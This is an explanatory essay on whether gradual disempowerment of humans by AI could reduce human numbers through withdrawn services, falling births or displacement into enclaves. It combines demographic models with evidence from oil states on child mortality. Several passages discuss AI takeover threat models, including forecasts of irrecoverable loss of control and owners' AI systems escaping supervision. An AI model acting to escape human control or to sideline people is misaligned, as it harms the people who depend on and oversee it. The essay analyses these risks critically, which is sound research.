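# How human disempowerment by AI could shrink the human population without famine

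## How losing influence could lead to fewer people

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures to artificial intelligence little by little, without a machine revolt or a sudden seizure of power. Earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly concerned systems that outmanoeuvre the people who built them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a slower process in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. In their account, firms, ministries and households hand work over to machines for ordinary competitive reasons, until nobody can reverse these decisions. They added that this could lead to human extinction.

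A population can be powerless and still be large. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Depopulation is a sustained fall in the number of living humans, whatever its cause. For disempowerment to lead to depopulation, it must raise deaths or lower births. Famine and violence are the most obvious ways this could happen, but hospitals and waterworks might also run down, people might have fewer children, or they might end up on land that nobody else wants. No society has yet gone through any of this because of AI, so the case rests on reasoning about incentives and on interpretations of human history.

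### Why it matters to be needed

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. First, people steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, people influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run unless people work, think, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and broadly consent to the rules. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present, but a government that lets its workforce sicken collects less revenue and fields a weaker army.

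David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, in August 2025 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. This interpretation of history is contestable, but it can be partly checked against rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue.

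Capable AI would remove the need for human workers. Economists usually reply that people will always find work at some wage, since even a worker who is worse at everything is relatively less bad at something. Duvenaud accepts the principle but answers that hiring someone has costs besides the wage. Employers do not want twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects they will eventually see adults in a similar way, as slow and error-prone additions to a process built for machines. Investors would then have little reason to fund human education. A hospital that kept a human surgeon when a machine was safer would look reckless, so even people who wanted to keep humans involved would feel pressure to replace them.

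A government funded by taxes on AI profits likewise depends less on what its citizens earn, and automated police and soldiers do not refuse orders out of sympathy. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the link between taxation and representation matters less than people's ability to rebel or stay away from work, which rulers have always had to consider. Duvenaud adds that citizens whose only income is a state payment would have good reason to spend their days lobbying for a larger one, and that officials would come to resent this.

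Pressures in one area also spread to others, even if every AI system obeys its owner. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The danger of losing influence depends on how much people lose. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs, though the economy around them may be rich, and this directly threatens their lives. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off in absolute terms, possibly better off than today. This need not kill anyone, but it could still shrink a population, because comfortable people can have very few children.

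Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which survival itself could become difficult. One is that necessities move out of people's price range. Consider a household with an income of 100 a month that spends 40 on food, heat and housing. Suppose its income doubles to 200, while machine industry bids up land and energy until the same goods cost 240. The household has twice the money and can no longer live on it. (The numbers are invented, and cheap machine labour would push many prices the other way, so the outcome turns on which effect is stronger for the things people cannot do without.)

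Firms may also stop maintaining the supply chains that serve human needs. If most customers are machines, or companies run by machines, a manufacturer may drop a medicine or a pump part that only people use, and people may then be unable to buy it even if they have the money.

The lay summary of *Position* argues briefly that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes" because it would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing takes a lot of resources. Kulveit and colleagues don't explain demographically how this would happen. They don't model births or deaths, and they don't say over what period the population would fall.

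Losing influence would not necessarily reduce the number of people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, Jedlička (2026) points out that accounts of these scenarios compare people under absolute disempowerment to cattle in an industrial farm, because people would have so little part in decisions. But farm cattle, which have no influence at all, are extremely numerous because somebody profits from keeping them. Human numbers would be threatened if people were both powerless and useless, and even then somebody would have to stop providing for them, or people would have to stop having children.

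Others who share the worry do not fill this gap either. Thezvi thinks humans probably would not survive gradual disempowerment for long, since most could not produce enough to justify the resources that sustain them. He also quotes a forecast by the AI researcher known as Davidad, who in early 2025 put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and actual extinction ten to twenty years away, because robotics is hard. The forecast separates the two events, but it is one person's guess and is not based on a demographic model. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, with "doom" defined as the destruction of much of what humanity values. That definition might include a world where ten billion people live comfortably but are irrelevant.

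In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment so that it can coexist with biological survival and material prosperity. They require a separate argument for extinction because human populations are scattered, live in different circumstances and can sometimes adapt after severe disruption. Evidence for one step in a pathway is not evidence for the next.

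### What has to happen in between

Applied to gradual depopulation, that standard yields a chain of four links:

1. Economies and states no longer need most people.
2. Provision for those people changes, or the conditions in which they form families do.
3. Deaths rise or births fall, by enough to reduce numbers.
4. Nothing corrects the decline.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, accepts the first step, that human wages would disappear, but disputes what follows. It argues that people own the capital, so the income from machine work would go to people. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and hand out the money. On this view, power would probably concentrate in a small number of owners and officials, and it is hard to see how they would lose control too, at least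 if AI systems do what their owners intend. Thezvi answers that ownership would not last in any meaningful sense, because owners who let their AI systems act freely will outcompete those who supervise them.

This dispute is decisive for extinction but matters less for depopulation. Even if the critics are right and a small class of owners keeps its wealth and access to medical care, everyone else may still have no wages, capital or bargaining power. Their survival would then depend on taxes and transfers that the owners may or may not support. The owners might be generous, but the population could also fall steeply while staying well above zero.

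A second complaint in the same notes is harder to answer. It is that the argument is abstract and lacks examples of strong incentives to do things that hurt people, such as "no longer making food", with some estimate of how strong those incentives are. Feeding people and giving them medical care might take a tiny share of a vastly larger economy, in which case indifference alone would hardly be a reason to stop. Duvenaud replies, in effect, that the share would not look tiny to anyone with other uses for the resources. He imagines a future in which the same resources could run millions of simulated beings with a better moral claim, so that maintaining a "legacy human" seems irresponsible. This is conjecture about future moral opinion, but it does identify a motive other than malice.

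Jedlička mainly attacks the last link, the absence of correction. He argues that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues includes only feedback loops in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and leaves out those that would slow the process. People notice what is happening to them and organise, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, which is hard to reconcile with a global decline. The European Union's tradition of employment and social protection, he expects, would absorb shocks that the United States might not. The Alignment Forum notes add that slow harm leaves time to understand it and to use AI in responding.

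Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in this scenario they no longer would. Revolt might remain a threat for longer, until security forces are automated too. Duvenaud thinks people could see the trouble coming and still fail to coordinate, as governments did before the First World War. Jedlička's criticism therefore shows that "nothing corrects it" is a substantial claim that needs its own support, but not that a correction would succeed. The claim could also hold in one country and fail in another, so a regional population could dwindle while the world's did not.

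### Three routes and the famine they are not

An acute famine is a surge of deaths over months or a few years because many people cannot get food. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario that ends in one. Region by region, covering farmland with solar panels and machine infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing crops. Humans protest but have no economic or political power. Within a few years after agriculture is abandoned, most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy. Three other routes would reduce the population more slowly and by different means.

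**Withdrawn services.** Food keeps arriving, but clinics, vaccination programmes, water treatment and power supplies close or decay. People die of infections, complications in childbirth and treatable chronic diseases. Because these deaths happen a few at a time, at different ages and from different causes, the total may be visible only in statistics, whereas everyone can see the shortage in a famine at once.

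**Falling births** could shrink the population without anyone dying early. Each generation is smaller than its parents', and the total drops as the older, larger generations die. AI could contribute by taking away the incomes people need to start families, or by offering companionship that competes with partners and children. Duvenaud also suggests a cultural mechanism. Groups whose customs discouraged reproduction used to disappear or lose out to others, and he thinks this kind of selection has weakened. His example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. Population decline through falling births is very slow, even in an extreme calculation. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) projects forward the recent five-year fall in the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44, and arrives at extinction in 2394, about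 369 years later. The calculation does not involve AI, and it assumes that nothing will reverse the trend for more than three centuries, so it is weak evidence of what will happen.

**Displacement into enclaves.** People lose their role in the main economy and are then displaced as land and energy go to other uses. They end up in a bounded area that depends on outsiders for some of its supplies. Deaths may rise there and births may fall because of poor land, pollution, crowding or bad medical care. Of the three routes, this is the closest to famine, because people in an enclave that cannot feed itself will starve if deliveries stop. The decline is slower if deliveries continue but always fall slightly short of what people need.

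### Early deaths and missing births

A town of 100,000 could shrink to 90,000 over several decades because its hospital closed and 10,000 people died who would otherwise still be living there, or because couples had fewer children while everyone lived a normal lifespan. A census would count 90,000 people in either case, so the population total alone is a poor measure of harm. Early deaths can also reduce births. If a woman dies at twenty because she can't get a blood transfusion, any children she would have had are never born.

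An early death clearly harms the person who dies, who loses years of life she would have had reason to value, and it harms the people who lose her. A missing birth has no such victim, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes the outcome worse. Some hold that a good life adds value to the world, so fewer good lives is a worse outcome even if no one is there to regret it. Others hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that a person who never exists cannot be worse off.

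Part of the disagreement can be resolved by asking why the birth rate is low. If people wanted two children but had none because they lacked an income or a maternity ward within reach, they have suffered a loss themselves, whatever one thinks about the unborn. If they had the means but preferred a life without children, it is much less clear that anything has gone wrong, although old people in a shrinking society may still lack care. Some cases in between are hard to classify, such as that of a person who loses interest in finding a partner after years with an AI companion that a company designed to keep her attention.

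## How death rates and birth rates determine population decline

A population changes size only through births, deaths and migration, and migration cancels out worldwide. A death's effect on future population depends heavily on the age of the person who dies. If many old people in a society die a few years early, its population will settle at a somewhat smaller size, whereas the same number of deaths among girls also reduces every later generation.

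### From children per woman to a growth rate

The usual starting point is the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have at the birth rates of a given year. To find out whether a population replaces itself, demographers count only the daughters who live long enough to become mothers. The result is the net reproduction rate, which is roughly:

Net reproduction rate ≈ total fertility rate × 0.488 × share of girls who survive to the mean age of childbearing

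The 0.488 is the share of births that are girls. *With a Whimper*, a book chapter on depopulation by the economists Geruso and Spears, gives the natural ratio as about 105 boys for every 100 girls, and 100 out of 205 is 48.8%. Suppose women average two children each and 98% of girls survive to the typical age of childbearing. A hundred women then have 200 children, of whom about 98 are girls, and about 96 of them reach that age. The net reproduction rate is 0.96, so each generation is 4% smaller than the last.

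Replacement fertility depends on survival. To keep the population constant, women need to average about 2.1 children if survival is 98%, and about 2.9 if it is 70%.

The net reproduction rate covers a whole generation. A second formula converts it into a yearly rate:

Long-run growth rate ≈ ln(net reproduction rate) ÷ length of a generation in years

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns a multiplier into a compounding rate. The logarithm is zero when the net reproduction rate is 1 and negative when the rate is lower. The length of a generation is the average age of mothers when they give birth, about 30 years in the examples below. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the yearly rate of decline gives the number of years the population takes to halve.

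### Four cases

| Case | Children per woman | Girls who survive to 30 | Net reproduction rate | Long-run growth per year | What happens to numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor survival | 2.2 | 70% | 0.75 | −0.95% | Halve in about 73 years |
| Few births | 1.0 | 98% | 0.48 | −2.46% | Halve in about 28 years |
| Poor survival and few births | 1.0 | 70% | 0.34 | −3.58% | Halve in about 19 years |
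| A single famine that kills 10% | Unchanged | Unchanged afterwards | Unchanged | Unchanged | Recover in about 10.5 years at 1% growth, never at zero growth |

For poor survival, the calculation is 2.2 × 0.488 × 0.70 = 0.75. The natural logarithm of 0.75 is about −0.286, and dividing by 30 gives a decline of 0.95% a year. With the same fertility and 98% survival, the population would grow by 0.17% a year, so the early deaths alone cause the decline.

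Fertility has the larger effect in these examples. Cutting survival to age 30 from 98% to 70% lowers the yearly growth rate by 1.1 percentage points, whatever the level of fertility. Cutting fertility from 2.2 to 1.0 lowers it by 2.6 points. Early deaths alone would have the same effect only if survival to age 30 fell to about 45%.

The examples also differ in how far they are from present conditions. Survival of 70% would be a health disaster. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) counted fewer than 5 million deaths of children under five in 2023, less than 4% of a year's births. But some countries already have fertility rates of about 1.0 or lower. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, a news report on recent research, gives 2025 rates of 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia. *Replacement Fertility* (2024)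 puts South Korea's rate at 0.72 in 2023. With 98% survival, that gives South Korea a net reproduction rate of 0.34 without any collapse in health, the same rate as in the case that combines few births with poor survival.

A famine that kills 10% of a population reduces its size but leaves later birth and death rates unchanged. If the population then grows by 1% a year, it makes up the loss in ln(1/0.9) ÷ 0.01, or about 10.5 years. At zero growth, it stays 10% smaller permanently. These figures assume that the famine kills evenly across ages and that birth and death rates then return to their earlier levels, which may not be true of real famines. By contrast, a population with poor survival loses 10% of its people every eleven years without any famine.

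A population reaches the growth rates for the three continuing cases only once its birth and death rates have stayed the same long enough for the proportions of young and old to stop changing. This is why South Korea's population is not yet halving every nineteen years. The country's present total fertility rate may also exaggerate the eventual decline. Geruso and Spears point out that when women postpone having children, the rate for a single year tends to be lower than the number of children they eventually have.

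A population also declines more slowly when mothers give birth later, because fewer generations fit into a century. If mothers gave birth at 35 on average instead of 30, the population with few births would halve in about 33 years rather than 28.

### Deaths after childbearing age

How long a woman lives after having her children does not affect the net reproduction rate. If a hospital closes and people die at 70 instead of 80, the next generation is still the same size, leaving aside any help grandparents give in raising children. The population becomes smaller because people live fewer years, but its long-run growth rate stays the same.

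When the yearly number of births is constant and deaths equal births, the population equals yearly births multiplied by life expectancy at birth. With 100 million births a year and a life expectancy of 73 years, that is 7.3 billion people. If life expectancy falls to 63, the population eventually settles at 6.3 billion, about 14% lower.

Over the transition there would be a billion excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected under earlier conditions. Afterwards the yearly number of deaths would return to 100 million, because everyone dies once and there would still be 100 million births a year. People would still be dying ten years younger than before, which would be visible in life expectancy but not in the yearly number of deaths.

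This result holds only if the extra deaths come mostly after childbearing age. If life expectancy dropped by ten years because young girls were dying, there would be fewer mothers in the next generation, and the decline would continue unless women had more children. Withdrawing health services would probably cause both kinds of death. Untreated heart disease mostly kills older people, while infections and complications in childbirth also kill people who would have gone on to have children.

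The COVID-19 pandemic temporarily lowered life expectancy but had little effect on the long-run trend. The UN Population Division estimates that world life expectancy dropped from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at the height of the pandemic. Since 2022, life expectancy has returned to earlier levels in nearly all countries. It would not recover in this way if services were permanently withdrawn.

### Population momentum

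A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement if it includes many young people who have not yet had children. Demographers call this effect population momentum.

Imagine a country in which everyone dies at 90 and all women have their children at 30. Past growth has left it with more young people than old. From year 0, each generation is 80% as large as the one before.

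| Years since fertility fell | Under 30 (millions) | Aged 30 to 59 | Aged 60 to 89 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| 30 | 32 | 40 | 30 | 102 |
| 60 | 26 | 32 | 40 | 98 |
| 90 | 20 | 26 | 32 | 78 |

After thirty years of below-replacement fertility, the country has 12 million more people than at the start. The 40 million young people are now middle-aged, and the small oldest generation has died and been replaced by a larger one. The population starts falling at its long-run rate of 20% a generation only in year 60, when each age group is a fifth smaller than the next older one.

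Population momentum can also prolong a decline. If women in this country returned to replacement fertility in year 90, the population would still fall from 78 million to 67 million over the next thirty years and to 61 million over the thirty after that, because so few young people would be left to become parents.

The UN figures show the same effect. The UN Population Division attributes 79% of the world's expected population growth up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to the youthful age structure left by past growth. The number of women aged roughly 15 to 49 will probably rise from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, but in countries whose populations have already peaked, the Division expects this number to fall by a third by 2054. According to *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*, an article from Kazakhstan's BAQ.kz, the Population Reference Bureau, an American research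 organisation, counted 121 countries and areas with fertility at or below replacement in 2026 and expects 58 of them to have more people in 2050 than now.

If AI caused births to collapse in the 2030s, the world's population might barely show it for a generation, although birth registers would show it within a year. Each death, by contrast, reduces the total immediately.

### Where the world is heading without AI

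In its 2024 projections, still the latest as of October 2026, the UN put that year's world population at 8.2 billion, life expectancy at 73.3 years and total fertility at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In the central projection, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN gives an 80% probability that the peak will come this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier.

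The UN also publishes variants that change only the birth rate. Rigzone's *Falling Fertility Threatens Energy Demand, WoodMac Warns*, an article in the energy trade press, reports that with low birth rates, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. With high birth rates, it reaches 14.3 billion in 2100 and is still growing.

The UN's central projection assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women now have fewer than two children on average. In a paper excerpted in August by Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the UN's numbers are too high. They calculate from recent birth registrations that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 children per woman, compared with the UN's 2.23. They put replacement fertility for the world at about 2.20. In AEI's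 *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, Fernández-Villaverde explains that this is higher than the usual 2.1 because of selective abortion and higher death rates among young women in emerging economies. On these figures, world fertility is already just below replacement, and if current trends continue, the population will peak at around nine billion in about 2056.

The paper accepts that the gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is within measurement error. The gap would also hardly matter if fertility stayed at 2.19, because a population that close to replacement takes about 4,600 years to halve. How much further fertility falls matters more.

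Past UN population projections have been fairly accurate over a few decades. Geruso and Spears note that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was about 3.6% off and its 1968 projection for 2000 was 4.6% off. Momentum makes this accuracy possible, because many of the people who will be alive in thirty years, and most of those who will be parents by then, have already been born. Momentum helps much less with projections for 2100. According to Qazinform, the UN's central figure for that year dropped from 11.21 billion in its 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in its 2024 edition.

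### Projections beyond 2100

In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) extended the UN's 2022 central projection to see what low fertility would do over several centuries. They followed the UN's birth and death rates until 2100 and left out migration, which changes the world total by only about 0.12%. After 2100, they moved each country's birth rates up or down by 3% every five years until fertility reached the same chosen level everywhere. They also assumed life expectancy would rise to 100 years. For each country, the model tracks every age group as its members grow older, have children and die.

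If world fertility settles at 1.2, the present level in East Asia, the population falls below one billion in 2340 and halves again by 2380. At 1.4, it reaches one billion in 2370. Geruso and Spears use the same projections. Their main example is a fertility rate of 1.66, because that was the rate in the United States in 2020. At that rate, fewer than 30 billion people would be born from now on, compared with about 120 billion born so far.

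Their chapter gives the years in which births would fall below 20 million and then below 10 million, compared with about 140 million in 2022. Births halve between those two years, so we can use the interval to check the simple formula. The last column below assumes 30-year generations and that nearly all girls survive to have children.

| Long-run fertility | Births below 20 million a year | Births below 10 million a year | Years between | Halving time from the formula |
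|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2495 | 2660 | 165 | 160 |
| 1.66 | 2345 | 2445 | 100 | 99 |
| 1.5 | 2275 | 2345 | 70 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 2240 | 2280 | 40 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 2235 | 2270 | 35 | 29 |

The agreement is close except at a fertility rate of 1.0, probably because births drop so early that the age structure has not yet settled.

Spears and colleagues also calculated what would happen if fertility later returned to replacement. The population would stabilise at about 8 billion if the recovery began in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if it began in 2175 after a period of very low fertility. With fertility at 1.66 before the recovery, each year of delay reduces the eventual population by about 0.7%, and a thirty-year delay reduces it by about 19%. A population that returns to replacement fertility therefore stabilises but does not regain the numbers it lost unless fertility rises above replacement.

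These projections show what follows if fertility settles at a given level, and Spears and colleagues say they are not predictions. In his later overview of the chapter, *Depopulation and longtermism*, Geruso also calls depopulation a risk, not a certainty. Historical records suggest that low fertility could last. In 27 countries with good records, average lifetime births per woman have fallen below 1.9 for some group born since 1950, and the average has not since risen above 2 in any of them. Geruso and Spears also cite a statistical forecast that gives a 90% chance of world fertility still being below replacement in 2300. They doubt that groups with large families will grow fast enough to prevent the decline. But the historical evidence is limited, because no country has had low fertility for anything close to three centuries.

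The model's treatment of deaths is a more serious limitation for studying disempowerment. Spears and colleagues found that raising life expectancy to 120 instead of 100 made little difference to the decline, partly because most of the improvement would come after childbearing age. They did not model a world in which health services fail and girls die young. Their results support the claim that longer lives would not prevent depopulation, but they can't show how much faster the population would fall if survival got worse.

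Geruso and Spears worry about a small population mainly because it would have fewer researchers, less specialisation and a smaller economy to draw on when responding to threats. They point out that a 0.1% tax on ten billion people would raise more money to deflect an asteroid than a 50% tax on ten million equally rich people. In an economy run by capable AI, machines could do the research and specialised work, so a fall in human numbers would not necessarily make the economy poorer. Whoever ran that economy would then have one less reason to care whether the human population recovered.

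### Measuring an effect of AI

None of these projections assumes that AI harms people or discourages them from having children. Any effect of AI on the population therefore has to be measured against a baseline that already includes a decline.

The world's total population would be a poor guide to whether AI had caused a decline. A total of 8 billion in 2100, for example, would be 2.2 billion below the UN's central projection but still a billion above its low variant, which does not involve AI. Birth and death rates at particular ages would be more informative, and the two pose different problems.

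Death rates have been falling, so a rise would stand out. The UN expects world life expectancy to reach about 77.4 years in 2054. If it instead stayed at 73.3 because services were running down, people would live about four years less than projected, even though life expectancy had not fallen. With constant births, the population would eventually be about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

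An effect on births would be much harder to detect because births are already falling. If fertility would have settled at 1.8 without AI but settled at 1.2 with it, the long-run decline would be 1.8% a year instead of 0.4%, and the population would halve in 39 years instead of 160. AI would be responsible for most of that decline, but an observer could measure only the fertility rate of 1.2, not the 1.8 that would have occurred without AI. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found country-specific downward trends in 219 of the 236 countries they studied, and they argue that none of the usual explanations accounts for the pattern.

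Comparing countries that adopt AI early with those that adopt it late might help show whether AI affects birth rates, but low birth rates may lead countries to adopt AI. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted by Rigzone, expects shrinking workforces to increase the incentive to invest in AI-driven automation. Early adopters could then have unusually few births even if AI had no effect on how many children people want or can afford.

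## Why institutions that do not need people might stop providing for them

Failing services would raise death rates only if somebody stopped paying for clinics, vaccines and waterworks. The argument for expecting this is that governments and firms pay for these services largely because they benefit from a healthy and educated population, and that capable AI would end that benefit. Nobody can observe this directly yet, so the closest evidence comes from states whose revenue comes mainly from oil or minerals.

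### The incentive argument

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, begins its argument with two reasons why states, companies and other large organisations look after people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether those in charge stay in charge, by voting or by threatening revolt.

A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens earn more, so spending on schools, roads and reliable courts brings in revenue later. Drago and Laine count welfare among these investments, because a safety net lets people take risks such as starting a business. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms offered programmers free meals and did their laundry because programmers were scarce and could leave.

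Suppose that AI does nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can. Developing it takes enormous capital, so a few companies and states control it, much as a few control an oilfield, and governments get their revenue by taxing those companies. The state no longer recovers the money it spends on teaching a child by taxing her wages later. Drago and Laine argue that although parents may still prefer a human teacher, this preference gives nobody a reason to fund the school. Similarly, a vaccination programme is partly an investment in future workers if the state depends on taxing wages, but without that dependence it is only a cost to the state.

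Rivalry between states could turn this indifference into a reason to cut support. A state that taxes its AI companies to support everyone has less money to build more AI, and Drago and Laine think it could fall behind states that spend nothing on support. They also expect stronger effects than in oil states. Even a selfish ruler of an oil state has some reason to prepare people for other work, because the oil will run out, and he needs workers, officials and soldiers in the meantime. AI does not run out, and together with robots it could replace all of these people.

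Drago acknowledged on the Limitless Podcast that governments and companies without an incentive to provide for people would not necessarily neglect them. Whether they did would depend on their other motives and on the cost. The pressure from rivals to cut this spending also varies. A state that spends 1% of its income on health care gives up little by continuing, unless its rivals are so closely matched that 1% matters.

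### Why states built schools and clinics

The argument relies on the historical claim that states built schools and public health systems because they needed productive workers and fit soldiers. Drago and Laine defend the part about workers by citing governments' incentives rather than records of what those governments were thinking. The incentives were real, but a government with other motives might have built the same schools.

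*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) cites research on two political motives for providing for people. European elites expanded welfare before the Second World War and during the Cold War because they felt threatened by the left. Governments have also used schools to teach political compliance. A ruler with either motive might educate people who were of no economic use to him.

Institutions' motives for providing for people would not all fade at the same time. Institutions would stop needing workers once machines did the work, but they might fear revolt until machines also did the policing. Religious or moral concern for the poor does not depend on either change. How much provision survived would therefore depend on how much each motive had contributed, which historians would have to work out for each country.

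A service may also outlast a government's reason for creating it. Eibl and Hertog note that welfare programmes tend to perpetuate themselves, partly because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. This may explain why governments seldom abolish a health service outright. The threat of protest offers less protection when a service's budget gradually falls behind its costs, because no single decision provokes people to protest.

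### Child survival in oil-rich countries

Rentier states allow a partial test of the argument, but theorists disagree about how their governments are likely to behave. Eibl and Hertog describe one school that expects rulers to buy political peace with generous welfare, and another that expects them to keep the money. On the second view, healthier and better-educated citizens add little to the ruler's revenue and may organise against him.

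Wigley (2017), in *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, found support for the second view. Across 167 countries over fifty years, those with little petroleum made more progress in reducing deaths among children under five. Wigley attributes this difference to where governments get their revenue, as Drago and Laine would. However, a country that makes less progress than others can still have a falling death rate.

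*Natural resources, child mortality and governance quality in African countries* (Tadadjeu, Njangang and colleagues, 2021) estimated that, in 50 African countries between 1996 and 2018, under-five mortality increased when resource income made up a larger share of the economy. This included deaths from pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria. Oil, gas and minerals had this effect but forests did not, and better governance reduced the harm. A small group can seize a mine or an oilfield more easily than a large forest, and a data centre is more like the mine in this respect.

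Measuring resources as a share of the economy can mislead. If a war destroys a country's farms and factories, oil becomes a larger share of its economy even if it pumps no more than before. A larger oil share would then correlate with child deaths that the war caused.

Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing countries that became resource-rich after 1950 with countries that stayed resource-poor. Newly rich countries had to start with less than one barrel of oil or gas equivalent per person a year and later pass ten. Smith included sixteen countries that met this test, left out six others for reasons such as earlier mineral wealth, and added Botswana for its diamonds. In the twelve newly rich countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, infant mortality was lower by 11 deaths per 1,000 births after extraction began. Average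 schooling in the poorer countries with education data rose by 0.89 years.

The mortality result is fragile. It is significant only at the 10% level, so if resources had no effect, chance would still produce a result this strong about one time in ten. Infant mortality had also begun to fall relative to the comparison countries before extraction started, so Smith warns that the effect may be spurious. He also compared each country with a weighted average of others in its region, chosen to match its earlier record. Infant mortality ended up lower than this benchmark in six countries, higher in three, and about the same in two.

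In *Oil, Growth, and Health*, Cotet and Tsui (2013) also found a benefit from oil, which reduced infant mortality in a sample of 150 countries, according to Tadadjeu and colleagues' summary.

Eibl and Hertog explain part of the disagreement. Most studies that find harm compare countries with the same income per person, but oil itself raises that income. In an invented example, 80 of every 1,000 babies in a poor country would die without oil. The country finds oil, its income triples, and the figure drops to 70. A researcher who compares it with manufacturing countries at its new income, where the figure is 30, will conclude that oil is associated with 40 extra deaths, although oil prevented 10. Cotet and Tsui are among the few who avoided this comparison.

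The unfair comparison is still useful for the incentive argument. The 40 deaths measure how far the government fell short of what its income would have allowed, and we would expect such a shortfall if rulers had little reason to spend on children. But the ten lives saved show that survival can improve despite the shortfall. Only a fall in survival could contribute to depopulation, and the studies conflict on whether survival falls.

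Oil is also a milder test than AI would be, because it brings in new revenue without putting most people out of work. In the AI scenario, wages disappear as the new revenue arrives. Smith did find that after extraction began, the rest of the economy was about 17% smaller per person than expected, but he could examine only ten countries and urges caution. No rich country has yet replaced most of its wage income with income from a resource, so the studies cannot show what would happen to hospitals in a country that did.

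Bellinger and Fails (2021), in *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?*, found that oil in undemocratic countries is especially likely to harm child survival when leaders do not expect to stay in power for long. Such leaders spend oil revenue on supporters who can keep them in power instead of on public services. If the same holds for revenue from AI, an insecure government would be more dangerous to its people than a secure one with the same revenue. But insecurity can also have the opposite effect, as it did in Oman.

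### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had natural resource income of just over $8,000 per person. Each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Eibl and Hertog report that the president's small entourage there monopolises the oil money, and that most people still live in abject poverty.

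The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea has two weaknesses. Eibl and Hertog give child mortality for one country and infant mortality for the other, so the levels may not be strictly comparable. More importantly, large-scale extraction began in 1966 in Oman but only in 1992 in Equatorial Guinea, according to Smith's data, so Equatorial Guinea had no oil boom to share for more than half of the period.

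Oman's own history is better evidence, because policy there changed abruptly while the country kept producing oil. Sultan Said, who ruled when Oman struck oil in the 1960s, was unwilling to spend the proceeds on his people. In his 1968 budget, 75% of spending went to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He believed that schools bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

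Marxist insurgents in the southern region of Dhofar rebelled anyway, aiming to liberate the whole country, and by 1970 a second movement was attacking towns elsewhere. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. By 1973, Oman had gone from 3 schools to 68 and from 13 clinics to 29. British diplomatic records suggest that Qaboos saw development as a way to prevent revolution, and Oman had enough oil money to enlarge the army too.

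Eibl and Hertog looked for the same pattern in countries around the world. Over the fifteen years after a mass movement began seeking to change the regime, oil-rich countries had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than oil-rich countries without such a movement, and more equal access to health care. These benefits appeared only when the movement wanted to take over the central government, not when it wanted to secede, presumably because a ruler can't buy off a demand for independence with public services.

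In these cases, people who were economically unnecessary could still avoid neglect if they were dangerous. That offers little reassurance if AI also makes people harmless. Drago and Laine argue that a ruler can reverse concessions once the danger has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless from the start.

Oman is evidence against the first of these claims. The government had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976, yet a generation later its health services had brought child mortality down to 9 per 1,000. But Sultan Qaboos may have feared that cuts would revive the rebellion. A ruler with automated police would not have that fear, and we can't infer from Oman what Qaboos would have done without it.

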